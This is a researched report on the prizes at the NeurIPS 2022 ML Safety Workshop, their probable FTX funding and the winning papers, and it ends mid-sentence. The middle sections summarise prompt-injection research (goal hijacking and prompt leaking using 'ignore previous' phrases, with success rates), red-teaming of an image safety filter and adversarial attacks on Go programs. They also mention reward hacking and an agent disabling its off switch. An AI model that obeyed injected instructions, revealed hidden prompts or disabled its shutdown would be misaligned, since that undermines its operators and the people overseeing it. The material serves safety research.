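# The paper prizes at the NeurIPS 2022 ML Safety Workshop and their FTX Future Fund money

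## The workshop and the $100,000 offer, to September 2022

The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety met on 9 December 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main annual conferences for machine learning (ML) research. In July its organisers had offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that explained how their work relates to existential risk from AI. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Accounts of the prizes attribute the money to the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that collapsed with the FTX cryptocurrency exchange about four weeks before the workshop. That attribution is plausible, but the public evidence for it is indirect.

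### The workshop

Most AI research appears at conferences, and the large ones also host independently run workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single research area. Researchers submit papers and present those that the organisers accept to the other participants. Each workshop usually advertises its own call for papers (NeurIPS, 2022). The conference suggested 22 September as a submission date, but the safety workshop gave authors until 30 September. The programme NeurIPS published for the day included a *Morning Poster Session* (2022) and a *Live Panel Discussion with the Invited Speakers* (2022).

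NeurIPS listed five organisers for the workshop: Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. Hendrycks, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, with Oliver Zhang in 2022. The NeurIPS listing does not mention CAIS, but CAIS includes the workshop among the past projects on its *CAIS Field Building* page.

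The organisers used "ML safety" to cover four kinds of research. The division comes from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues.

- Robustness is the design of systems that hold up against attackers and highly unusual situations. An example is training an image classifier so that nobody can make it misread a picture by slightly altering the pixels.
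- Monitoring means detecting misuse, anomalies and unexpected behaviour in a model. One branch of it is the search for Trojans, hidden behaviours that make a neural network act differently when some condition unknown to the defender is met.
- Alignment is the attempt to build models that represent and safely pursue human values, which are hard to specify. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, discuss a set of 25 text adventure games whose makers labelled actions as morally good or bad, so that researchers can measure how an agent behaves while it plays.
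- Systemic safety is the use of ML against wider risks in how people and institutions handle AI systems. Cyberdefence is the simplest case.

### The two prize pools

Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, announced the workshop in July 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers are concerned about existential risk ("x-risk"). He divided the $100,000 into $50,000 for best paper awards and $50,000 for "X-Risk Analysis Prizes". He did not say in the post how many awards each pool would cover or who would judge them.

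The sum was large for a workshop. Another workshop at the same conference offered one prize of $500 and two of $200 in its *Call for Papers* (2022), in total less than a hundredth of the safety workshop's prize money.

For the risk analysis awards, authors had to "adequately explain" how their work relates to existential risk from AI and "engage with existing arguments for existential risks or strategies to reduce them". The "or" meant that an author could take it as given that AI might cause extinction and discuss only a way of making that less likely. "Adequately" reads more like a pass mark than a ranking, although a fixed pool could not have paid every author who passed.

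The month before the announcement, Hendrycks had published a template with Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois. He set none in the announcement itself, but the earlier one is the best guide to what he would have counted as adequate.

### What a risk analysis looked like

Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed most of their method from safety engineering. They start from a rough equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

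The multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact, and the equation isn't meant for calculating with numbers. A chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), be located far from towns (less exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). Of the four research areas, robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, alignment lowers the hazard from the model itself, and systemic safety can act on all three. In a longer version of the equation, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide by the ability to cope with an accident. If people lose control of a very capable AI system, that ability may be zero, and the risk then has no upper limit.

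They also give a reason to value small improvements. A system that succeeds with probability p has k "nines" of reliability, where k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four. For most products, more reliability is hardly worth pursuing past some level, but a permanent catastrophe cannot be allowed to happen even once. If such a catastrophe occurs at random at a constant rate, one more nine cuts the rate tenfold and makes the expected time until it happens ten times longer.

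An author did not need to show that a paper would prevent a particular disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika think that demand is mistaken because accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause. They accept indirect contributions, such as cheaper safety features or a better safety culture. This makes the analysis much easier for an ordinary ML researcher to write, but it also makes a weak analysis harder to reject, because almost any careful work improves safety culture a little.

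Hendrycks and Mazeika limit this leniency with what they call the safety-capabilities balance. Authors should measure how much a method improves safety and how it affects general capabilities, for instance through accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. If both improve, the model may simply have become more capable, which can help or harm safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this to training language models on user preferences, and warn that it can amount to making models more intelligent, "as users prefer smarter models". Many researchers regard such training as central to alignment, so those submitting work on it would have had more to explain than those submitting work on robustness.

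Their appendix includes the X-Risk Sheet, a form with 15 questions, some answered in writing and others by ticking a box. One completed example covers *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a well-known robustness paper that introduced a form of adversarial training. For each training picture, an algorithm searches the slightly altered versions within a fixed distance of the original for the one that the network gets most wrong. The network then learns from that version. Repeating this over the whole training set produces a classifier that is much harder to fool.

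The example connects this to human extinction through the objectives given to AI systems. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want from a system, so they train it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in. A powerful system that optimises the proxy finds its flaws, much as an attacker with full knowledge of the target would. A proxy that withstands attack would be harder to game. The danger Hendrycks and Mazeika describe is an AI with significant power over human lives that scores well on its proxy while doing something people do not want.

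They also list indirect effects. Robust monitoring tools are harder for an adversary to defeat, and a clear measure of robustness gives other researchers something to improve on. They tick the box for competitive pressures because adversarial training lowers accuracy on normal pictures and makes training considerably more expensive, which is why most image classifiers in use do without it.

A later question requires the authors to argue against their own paper by explaining how it might speed up AI capabilities or bring existential risks closer. They report that other research had used adversarial training to improve language models, and they judge this a one-off gain with little room to grow.

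Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that the distance between two pictures may have nothing to do with the flaws in an AI system's objective, which is the weakest step in their example. They reply that the general method could carry over once somebody finds a suitable measure of distance for objectives. This is a hope about future research, and the robustness paper has no evidence for it. Their treatment of the loss of accuracy is also awkward. They count it in the paper's favour on the safety-capabilities balance, since a method that makes models worse at their usual task is unlikely to speed up AI. But the loss is also the main reason that companies don't adopt the method, which can't reduce risk if nobody uses it.

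An author who wrote something like this, including its concessions, would very probably have met the announcement's conditions. This would have taken some reading and perhaps a page or two of writing beyond the already finished paper.

### What the organisers wanted

The organisers hoped to get mainstream ML researchers to discuss existential risk. Zhang put this most directly when he advertised jobs at CAIS under the name oliver z. He wrote that the centre's mission was "to promote safety and [attention to] x-risk in the broader ML community". He wanted most ML researchers to know the arguments for risks from AI, and a significant proportion to work directly on the relevant safety problems. He listed workshops and competitions among the ways to achieve this.

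The risk analysis awards suit that purpose better than the best paper awards do, because nobody could qualify for them without reading at least some of the arguments about extinction, while a best paper prize can go to somebody who has never thought about it. Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a reason to work on a field's habits. They list a field's incentives among the causes of accidents, including whether people get any reward for safety work that does not advance capabilities. They cite an estimate, from a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. That figure may not carry over to machine learning.

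The organisers wrote differently for the conference's own audience. In the description that NeurIPS published, they referred to "long-term and long-tail safety risks" but did not mention existential risk or the prizes, which included $50,000 for writing about extinction.

Hendrycks also claimed in the announcement that, "to our knowledge", no earlier workshop at a leading ML conference had both stressed existential risk and discussed it openly. The claim seems defensible, but only because he worded it so narrowly. Three years earlier, Krakovna had co-organised a Safe ML workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. According to Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), one of the workshop's main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Its topics included reward hacking (an AI system exploiting flaws in its objective) and side effects, both familiar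 from discussions of existential risk. Long-term AI safety was therefore not new to the big conferences in 2022, though the organisers could claim that the emphasis on existential risk and the open use of the term were new.

### Did the Future Fund back the prizes?

The Future Fund was the grantmaking fund of the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic side of the FTX exchange. It launched publicly in late February 2022. In its first public update, in June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

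Of these, 168 were regrants, worth about $31 million in total. The fund had given more than 100 outside people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, from which they could recommend grants. Staff screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and typically decided within 72 hours. Most regrants (110 of the 168) were for less than $50,000, but a $100,000 prize pool would not have been unusual.

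Two of the regrants in the June update closely resemble the workshop prizes. One was $50,000 for prizes in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS 2022 to find hidden behaviours in neural networks. The other was $30,000 for three best paper prizes at a workshop on adversarial robustness at ECCV, a computer vision conference, with a preference for papers relevant to long-term threats. The Center for AI Safety lists both projects next to the NeurIPS workshop among its past projects. The fund also paid for larger contests, including $250,000 for a prize for tasks that bigger language models do worse on. In June it named further "tests of prizes" as a priority for the rest of the year.

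FTX gave CAIS at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to a court motion by the bankrupt company cited in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* dates the payments to between May and September, a period that includes the July announcement. The total is at least 65 times the prize pool, but neither report connects any of the money to the workshop.

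No source found so far directly confirms that the prize money came from the Future Fund. Hendrycks named no funder in the announcement, and neither did the organisers when they advertised the prizes again that autumn. No funder appears in the conference's listing or on the CAIS project page. The workshop's own website no longer opens, and no archived copy has been found. The Future Fund's public list of grants, in a copy dated 27 July 2022, has entries for the Trojan and ECCV prizes but none for the workshop.

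These gaps are only weak evidence against the attribution. The organisers' autumn advertisement also named no funder for the Trojan competition, although the Future Fund had approved its prize money. The June update came out before the workshop's prizes were public. The July list had fewer than fifty regrants, although the fund had made at least 168 by then.

Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work, may also have backed the offer. In February 2023 it recommended a grant to CAIS that also supported "prizes for safety-related competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference", according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023). That grant came after FTX collapsed, so it does not settle who backed the offer in July. The Future Fund is the most likely backer at that date, because it was already funding prizes for the same organisers,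 but no public document confirms that it promised the $100,000.

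## The winning papers, December 2022

According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Trusting the Process*, the organisers announced ten best paper awards in the closing remarks of the online workshop. AE Studio, a software company whose researchers won one of the awards, also gives the number as ten in its essay *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous* and says that the workshop accepted more than 100 papers. An even split of the $50,000 pool would have come to $5,000 per paper, but no source gives the actual sums.

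### Who won

No list from the organisers has turned up, but authors or their institutions have announced five of the ten awards. The University of Oxford announced one in *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, and AE Studio and Santa Clara University's Markkula Center each report one of their own. Gleave, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit FAR AI, lists a fourth on a CV. Javier Rando announced the fifth two days after the workshop.

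| Paper | Authors | Institutions | Research area | Who reports the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All's Well That Ends Well* | Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond, Alessandro Abate | Oxford | Alignment | University of Oxford |
| *Ignore Previous Prompt* | Fábio Perez, Ian Ribeiro | AE Studio | Robustness | AE Studio |
| *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* | Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and nine others | FAR AI, MIT, Berkeley and others | Robustness | Gleave |
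| *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* | Javier Rando and Daniel Paleka, with David Lindner, Lennart Heim and Florian Tramèr | ETH Zurich, Centre for the Governance of AI | Monitoring | Rando |
| *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* | Betty Li Hou, Brian Patrick Green | Santa Clara University | Alignment | Markkula Center for Applied Ethics |

AE Studio says it won "in the category of 'adversarial robustness'", which implies there were other categories. None of the other four announcements mentions a category, so the areas in the table for those papers are based on their subjects.

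The other five winners are unidentified. AE Studio mentions winning papers from MIT, Oxford, DeepMind and Berkeley. None of the five known papers seems to have come from DeepMind, so at least one of the other five probably did.

Acceptance at the workshop does not show that a paper won a prize. Gleave's CV lists two further papers there, both without an award. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter written on the day of the workshop, listed fifteen accepted papers as especially interesting, and only two of them are known winners. The rest included a study of how a language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence, and an experiment in which debate did not help people answer questions better. Either could be among the five unidentified winners, but there is no evidence that it is.

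### Side effects in reinforcement learning

The Oxford paper is about a problem in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to take the actions that earn the most reward. The agent has no incentive to protect anything the reward leaves out. If a robot's only reward is for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands in the shortest path, the robot will learn to knock the vase over. Its designers could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but they can't list everything they want left alone.

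A common answer is to subtract a general penalty for changing things:

Adjusted reward = task reward − λ × distance

The distance measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, such as its starting state, and λ sets how much this matters.

A made-up case with the robot shows why the distance is hard to choose. The robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each step. The direct path takes 5 steps and breaks the vase, for a score of 5. The path around the vase takes 7 steps, for a score of 3, so with no penalty the robot breaks the vase.

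Now suppose the distance is the number of objects that differ from their original state. The direct path changes both the box and the vase, so it scores 5 − 2λ. The longer path changes only the box, so it scores 3 − λ. Doing nothing scores 0. The robot therefore takes the longer path only if λ is between 2 and 3. Below 2 it still breaks the vase, and above 3 it stays where it is, because moving the box would score less than 0. If the longer path takes 8 steps, no value of λ makes the robot choose it.

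The penalty fails here because it also punishes the change the robot is supposed to make. If the distance excludes the box, the direct path scores 5 − λ and the 7-step path scores 3, so the 7-step path wins for any λ above 2.

Experiments had already found this trade-off. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested simple penalties in a simulated world where agents had to build or remove patterns without disturbing nearby ones. The penalties almost always made the agents worse at their tasks. In one difficult task, even fairly mild penalties almost entirely stopped the agent from finding the exit, without making it any safer.

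Griffin, Skalse, Hammond and Abate tried to avoid the trade-off with what the University of Oxford calls "bespoke distance-impact metrics". The university says these prevented side effects and still let the agent complete its task, but it gives no figures for either. "Bespoke" suggests that the distance has to suit the task, as it does when it leaves out the box. If so, somebody still has to decide which changes are acceptable, which is some of the work that a general penalty was meant to save.

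The choice of baseline also matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) includes a test in which an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Suppose the penalty compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken, so the agent can collect its reward and then avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The agent has no reason to do this if the baseline at each step is what would happen if it did nothing from that point on.

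The experiments also covered a more serious side effect, an agent disabling its own off switch. All the penalties that used the starting state as the baseline prevented this, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible.

### Prompt injection

The AE Studio paper has aged better than most research on language models from 2022, because the weakness it describes is still there.

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes hidden instructions, for example to correct the grammar of whatever the user types. The software joins these instructions to the user's text and sends both to the model. The model has no reliable way to tell which words came from the company, so a user can type in new instructions and the model may follow them. This is prompt injection. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied two forms of it:

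- In goal hijacking, the attacker gets the model to abandon its task and print a text of the attacker's choice.
- In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the model to reveal the hidden instructions.

The researchers wrote a program called PromptInject that assembles attacks from interchangeable parts: an instruction to ignore what came before, a run of separator characters, and the text the model should print. They tried the attacks on 35 sample applications from OpenAI's website, using versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. Varying the parts showed which ones mattered.

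Goal hijacking worked 43.6% of the time without a separator and 58.6% of the time with a ten-character one. Twenty characters worked no better than ten. The success rate also depended on the text the attack was trying to produce. GPT-3 printed a harmless sentence in 70.0% of attempts, a hateful one in 58.6% and a violent one in 49.3%, so it was somewhat less likely to print harmful content.

Prompt leaking was harder. A plain request to print the instructions succeeded in 2.9% of attempts, or one application out of 35. Asking the model to spell-check the instructions instead raised the rate to 12.1%, and a slight change of wording raised it to 23.6%. A defence that stops one phrasing may therefore do little against another.

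Perez and Ribeiro also concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable, but their evidence for this is weaker. The success rate was 13.8% for the smallest model, ada, 29.5% for babbage, 23.8% for curie, 30.5% for the first version of davinci and 58.6% for the second. There is hardly any trend from babbage to the first version of davinci, so the conclusion depends mostly on the second version. A model that is better at following instructions is presumably also better at following an attacker's, which would explain the jump, but five models from one company cannot establish a general rule.

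The paper's summary also refers to attacks on GPT-3 "in production settings", although the 35 prompts were published examples, not live products. OpenAI had released ChatGPT shortly before the workshop, and by the day of the workshop, according to *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, hundreds of Twitter users had found ways around its safety features. Some had extracted its hidden instructions, a case of prompt leaking in a live product with more than a million users.

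Researchers have since found many more methods of prompt injection. *SoK*, an October 2026 classification of these attacks, describes the range of possible attacks as unbounded. It lists the method Perez and Ribeiro used, overriding earlier instructions, along with many others, such as encoding the attack, splitting it into pieces and disguising it as a message from the system. Some injections also spread from one model to the next when developers chain several together.

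### A safety filter with 17 concepts

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released openly in 2022, came with a filter meant to block explicit pictures. The filter, a simple form of monitoring, converts each finished picture into a list of numbers representing its content and compares that list with stored lists for 17 unwanted concepts. If the picture is too close to any of them, the user doesn't see it.

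*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, by Rando, Paleka and colleagues, showed that it was easy to get disturbing pictures past the filter. The filter's developers had published its stored numbers but not the words they stood for, so users could run it without knowing what it was meant to block. The researchers reverse-engineered it and found that it targeted sexual content but did not check for violence.

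The filter failed in two separate ways: a determined user could evade it even on the subject it covered, and it did not block violent pictures at all. The second failure is arguably worse for a company that builds a product on the model, because the company could easily assume that a "safety filter" covers violence. Better documentation would have prevented that mistake with almost no effort, though attackers would also have learned from it what to avoid.

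Later work showed that filters of this kind have a deeper limit, because a picture and a line of text that are each harmless can be harmful together. Image generators can now write legible text inside pictures, and in 2025 Tong Liu and colleagues showed that users can easily exploit this to produce unsafe content. Current filters do not handle it well, according to MCML's *Volker Tresp and His Team Win ReGenAI @CVPR 2025 Best Paper Award* (2025), a notice from a Munich research centre. Other researchers built Espresso, a filter designed to be more robust, which won a prize at a computer security conference, according to the University of Waterloo's *Anudeep Das, Vasisht Duddu, Rui Zhang and N. Asokan win Best Paper* (2025).

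### Beating a Go program without being good at Go

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. Such a program, called an adversarial policy, plays repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo and learns whatever wins, whether or not it would work against other opponents.

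The attacking programs won by causing KataGo to make serious blunders. They otherwise played poorly, and human amateurs beat them easily. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn the method and consistently beat the superhuman programs without a computer's help.

This is probably the most striking result among the known winners, because KataGo was superhuman on average and still had a weakness that a patient attacker could find. Many people would expect a system so much better than humans to be reliable. Go is also easier to defend than most uses of AI, which lack its fixed rules and clear winner.

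Wang and colleagues first posted the paper in November 2022 and revised it until July 2023, so the judges may have seen a version without some of the findings above. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2023 and gave it one of the talks reserved for the top 10% of accepted papers.

Defending Go programs against such attacks was still a research topic in 2025. That year Gleave, Wang and three colleagues published *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* at the AAAI conference, according to ML Anthology's *Gleave, Adam*.

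### An ethics paper among the winners

Hou and Green's paper grew out of an undergraduate ethics fellowship. They divide the alignment problem into levels, from individuals and families up to organisations, nations and the whole world. Their case study is content policy. A user, a social media company and a government may each want different things from the system that decides which posts people see, so the system can be aligned with one of them but not the other two.

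Hou had hesitated to send the paper to a machine learning conference because, Hou told the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, such conferences rarely take ethics papers. The award suggests that the judges took a broad view of alignment, and that a paper could win without attacking a model or proposing an algorithm.

### The risk analysis awards

No list of recipients has turned up for the $50,000 in risk analysis awards. It is not known whether the organisers made any of these awards or, if they did, how many and how large they were. None of the announcements by the five known winners mentions a risk analysis award.

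This lack of public mentions is only weak evidence that the awards were never made. Any university will advertise a best paper award, but in 2022 it would have had to explain an award for discussing human extinction. Half of the best paper winners are also missing from the public record, though there is good evidence that all ten existed.

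## The collapse of FTX and who paid the awards

The organisers promised the awards before FTX went bankrupt and announced the winners afterwards. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX's 'Effective Altruism' Future Fund Team Resigns*. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. The FTX companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 and 14 November, according to Digital Money Box's *FTX Ramps Up Restitution Efforts, Subpoenas AI Firm CAIS Over $6.5M Investment*. The workshop met on 9 December. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to CAIS, part of which supported prizes at NeurIPS 2022.

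No public document records a payment to any winner. The most likely account is that the best paper winners received their money and that Open Philanthropy eventually covered the cost, but the evidence is circumstantial.

### The Open Philanthropy grant

The grant was mainly for the CAIS Philosophy Fellowship, a seven-month programme for philosophers working on AI safety. Open Philanthropy says it "also supported" a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes for "safety-related competitions" at NeurIPS 2022. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures, the foundation behind the grant, says how much went to each. The ML Safety Workshop's $100,000 would have been 7% of the total, or just over 10% with the $50,000 for the Trojan Detection Challenge, so the grant could easily have covered both.

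This is strong evidence that a funder other than FTX covered some of the NeurIPS 2022 prizes, but weaker evidence about the paper awards, because "competitions" fits the Trojan challenge better. The Center for AI Safety calls that event a competition and lists the workshop as a separate project, and people do not usually call best paper awards a competition. But Open Philanthropy used the plural, so it either counted the Trojan challenge's tracks as separate competitions or also meant another event, and the workshop awards are the obvious candidate.

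The Trojan challenge does seem to have changed funders. The Future Fund originally approved its prize money, but the website of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) lists only Open Philanthropy as a sponsor. The site's latest news item is from 4 February, after the competition ended, so the organisers may well have rewritten the sponsor line after the collapse. Alternatively, Open Philanthropy may have sponsored other costs from the start, such as the $100 computing grants for student teams.

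The Trojan Detection Challenge prizes fell due at almost the same time as the paper awards. In the challenge's *FAQ*, the organisers promised to send the money as soon as possible after announcing the winners in November. They later told entrants, in *Competition workshop information and free registrations*, that they had moved the announcement to an online meeting on 8 December. CAIS therefore had two sets of NeurIPS winners to pay in the same week, less than a month after the bankruptcy. It would have made sense to ask one funder for help with both.

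Open Philanthropy may also have taken over the Future Fund's commitment to the ECCV prizes. The robustness workshop in the grant description could be the ECCV workshop, but Open Philanthropy does not name the conference and may have meant a later event.

The dates don't show when the winners were paid. CAIS could have paid them in December and reimbursed itself from the grant, or the winners could have waited until February or later. Open Philanthropy wrote that the grant "will support" philosophers but "also supported" the prizes, which suggests only that the prizes were already over.

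### What happened to similar prizes

CAIS cancelled at least one competition. Its forum announcement, *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, offered $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning idea for a new benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. It promised at least $100,000 in total and up to $500,000, with support from the Future Fund's regranting programme. Readers later asked whether the competition was still open, since its website was down. Someone replied that CAIS had cancelled it, probably for lack of funding, and referred them to Zhang for details.

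Zhang, posting as Oliver Z, wrote that "due to the FTX Collapse, the competition was no longer funded". Zhang didn't name the competition, but the comment reads like an answer to that question and is very likely about the benchmark prizes. There is no reason to apply it to the paper awards.

The two cases also differ in what CAIS owed people. The benchmark competition was due to accept entries until August 2023, so most potential entrants had probably not started. The workshop's authors had finished and submitted their papers before the collapse, so cancelling their awards would have broken a promise to them.

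CAIS took a different approach to Autocast, a competition to build AI systems that forecast events. On 31 December 2022, the user hrosspet (2022) asked in *Source of funding* whether the prize money came from FTX, because this affected the risk of winning an award. The organisers replied on 10 January that they were still waiting for Open Philanthropy's funding decision, and that CAIS would pay for the $125,000 round itself if Open Philanthropy declined. They did not answer the question about FTX.

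This exchange is probably the best indirect evidence that the workshop winners got paid. It shows that CAIS was seeking prize money from Open Philanthropy a month before the February grant, and was prepared to spend $125,000 of its own on a competition that was still running. CAIS would therefore probably not have refused to pay $50,000 to authors whose awards it had already announced.

Prizes that the Future Fund was going to pay directly were at greater risk. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) had mentioned early drafts of prizes that the fund might launch itself. The fund later opened the AI Worldview Prize, which offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its assumptions about the future of AI. After resigning, Beckstead added a note that it was "very unlikely that these prizes will be paid out". One would-be entrant had already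 done a couple of weeks of research and had planned another five. Open Philanthropy later announced its own contest on the subject, but no other organisation owed anything to entrants in the original one, whereas the workshop winners could at least turn to CAIS.

### Whose money it probably was

CAIS had enough money to pay the awards by itself. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a summary of CAIS's tax return, lists revenue of $6,660,060 and spending of $816,760 for 2022, and year-end assets of $5,943,414. CAIS described hosting the workshop as one of its key activities, so it was presumably responsible for the awards.

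The source of that money is much less clear. If the revenue figure includes all of FTX's $6.5 million, FTX provided about 98% of it and everybody else about $160,000. In that case, any award CAIS paid from its general funds that December would have been mostly FTX money, even if nobody had earmarked it for prizes. But Cause IQ also lists an undated grant of $5,160,000 from Good Ventures. The 2022 revenue is too small to include both that grant and the full $6.5 million, and the summary does not break the total down by donor.

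Judging by its tax figures, CAIS seems to have owed about $100,000 on 31 December 2022, almost exactly the size of the prize pool. CAIS was founded in April 2022, so its assets at the end of the year should equal its revenue minus its spending, plus whatever it owed. Revenue minus spending comes to $5,843,300, which is $100,114 less than its assets. One would expect a debt of this size if CAIS had promised the awards but not yet paid them, but it may be a coincidence. A new organisation with five employees could easily owe that much in salaries, invoices and Trojan prizes, and the summary does not itemise the debts.

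CAIS may have paid the winners with FTX money it had received by September, when FTX's payments ended. But it would have had to do so within weeks of the bankruptcy, when AI groups were already worried about having to return their grants. People connected to several of them said so anonymously in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. The cancelled benchmark competition is also evidence against this explanation. Either the money for it had never arrived, or CAIS had it and chose not to spend it, in which case CAIS would probably have been just as careful with the workshop awards.

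The evidence fits better with Open Philanthropy having replaced the money. That would explain the grant's wording, the sponsor line on the Trojan website and the organisers' reply about Autocast. However, none of these mentions the paper awards, and a payment record from CAIS or a winner would be stronger evidence than all three.

The case that the awards went unpaid depends on the fact that none of the five known winners mentions a sum of money. But none seems to have complained in public either, and people who are owed several thousand dollars often do. It would have been easier to pay winners less than they expected, because the workshop's authors knew only the size of the two pools. Winners of the Trojan Detection Challenge knew what they were owed, since its *Prizes* page listed an amount for each place, from $10,000 for the best detector down to $500.

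If CAIS needed to save money after the collapse, it could have dropped the risk analysis awards without breaking a promise to any particular person, because no author knew that they had won one. That would explain why no recipients are known, but there is no direct evidence that CAIS dropped the awards.

### FTX's claim against CAIS

FTX's new management spent the next two years trying to recover money for customers and other creditors. In a court filing of 25 October 2023, it asked for a subpoena to make CAIS hand over records of the $6.5 million, including any agreements and contracts. PYMNTS reported that the two sides had spoken by phone on 22 August and exchanged emails in early October. FTX said that CAIS had refused to account for the money voluntarily and had not answered a formal request of 10 October. PYMNTS had received no comment from CAIS, despite asking for one, when it published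 its article.

CAIS's silence does not mean it misused the money. Another nonprofit, which FTX later took to court, also ignored some of FTX's messages in 2023. Its head said that all the lawyers they interviewed had advised waiting, because it was unclear whether FTX could settle yet.

The records might have shown whether any of the $6.5 million was for the workshop, but they are not public, and neither is any report of how the dispute ended. CAIS may have settled quietly, as many charities did. A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that FTX had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. The terms varied. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, repaid all $26.8 million it had received from FTX and its foundation, while GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, got a discount for legal and administrative costs.

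Most of the $6.5 million must have been for something other than prizes. Even if it included the Trojan and ECCV prizes, the workshop's $100,000 and the maximum $500,000 for benchmark ideas, these add up to $680,000, about a tenth of the total. CAIS could therefore have repaid much of the money without the workshop awards being involved.

### Could a winner have had to repay an award?

In a US bankruptcy, the company's new managers can try to recover certain payments it made before it failed, which is known as clawback. Federal law allows this for payments from the previous two years if the company meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got less than fair value in return. A donor gets nothing of financial value for a gift, so a charity that had accepted FTX's money in good faith could still have to return it. A commenter in the forum thread *habryka's quick takes* thought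 Effective Ventures settled for this reason, since it probably had no workable defence against clawback of the money it received in 2022.

The managers can also pursue people who received the money from the first recipient. GiveWell, one such recipient, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity and passed it on to the charities it recommends. In May 2024 it returned $625,000, partly so that FTX could not pursue those charities. If CAIS used FTX money for the awards, a winner would have been in a similar position to GiveWell, having received the money through an intermediary.

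A winner would have had a better defence than CAIS. A later recipient can keep the money if they gave value for it, acted in good faith and did not know that the original payment was open to challenge. The winners could plausibly argue that their papers were the value, but this might fail because most of them would probably have written the papers anyway. They would also have known about FTX's collapse by December 2022, but they had little reason to connect their awards with the Future Fund because the organisers had not named it in the offer.

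A lawsuit over one award would also have made little financial sense. FTX's senior lawyers reportedly charged about $2,000 an hour, so an even share of the best paper pool, $5,000, would have paid for about two and a half hours of one lawyer's time. The lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations and started with the largest. They concluded that the smallest were not worth pursuing, although many people with grants under $50,000 received letters asking for the money back.

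FTX had two years from its bankruptcy to sue, so the deadline passed in November 2024. It could have asked the court for more time but apparently did not. Letters and negotiations alone did not extend the deadline. A claim survived only if FTX had already sued or the recipient had signed a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the deadline during negotiations. The 2023 filing against CAIS was a request for documents, not a lawsuit to recover money. Unless FTX sued CAIS before the deadline or the two signed a tolling agreement, its claim to any money not yet repaid has expired.

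Recipients outside the United States may have to wait longer to be safe from a claim, because FTX could in theory sue them under local law. In New Zealand, for example, the time limit for suing is six years. This could matter to the winners in Oxford and Zurich if their awards came from FTX money, though FTX is unlikely to hire foreign lawyers over a few thousand dollars. If the money came from Open Philanthropy, the winners never had anything to return.

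## Whether the prizes brought researchers into safety work

CAIS meant the prizes to draw machine learning researchers into safety work. They may well have drawn in a few, but nobody has measured how many. The only estimate was made for CAIS and depends mostly on guesses. Several of the known winners were already safety researchers.

### The 2023 estimate

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers the workshop, the Trojan Detection Challenge and a social event at a conference. The modellers budgeted $110,000 for the workshop, including $100,000 for prizes and $520 for the event itself. These are planned costs, so they do not show what CAIS paid.

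The modellers measured the benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Robustness has a relevance of 1, Trojan research has 10, and research with little bearing on safety has 0. The formula for each participant is:

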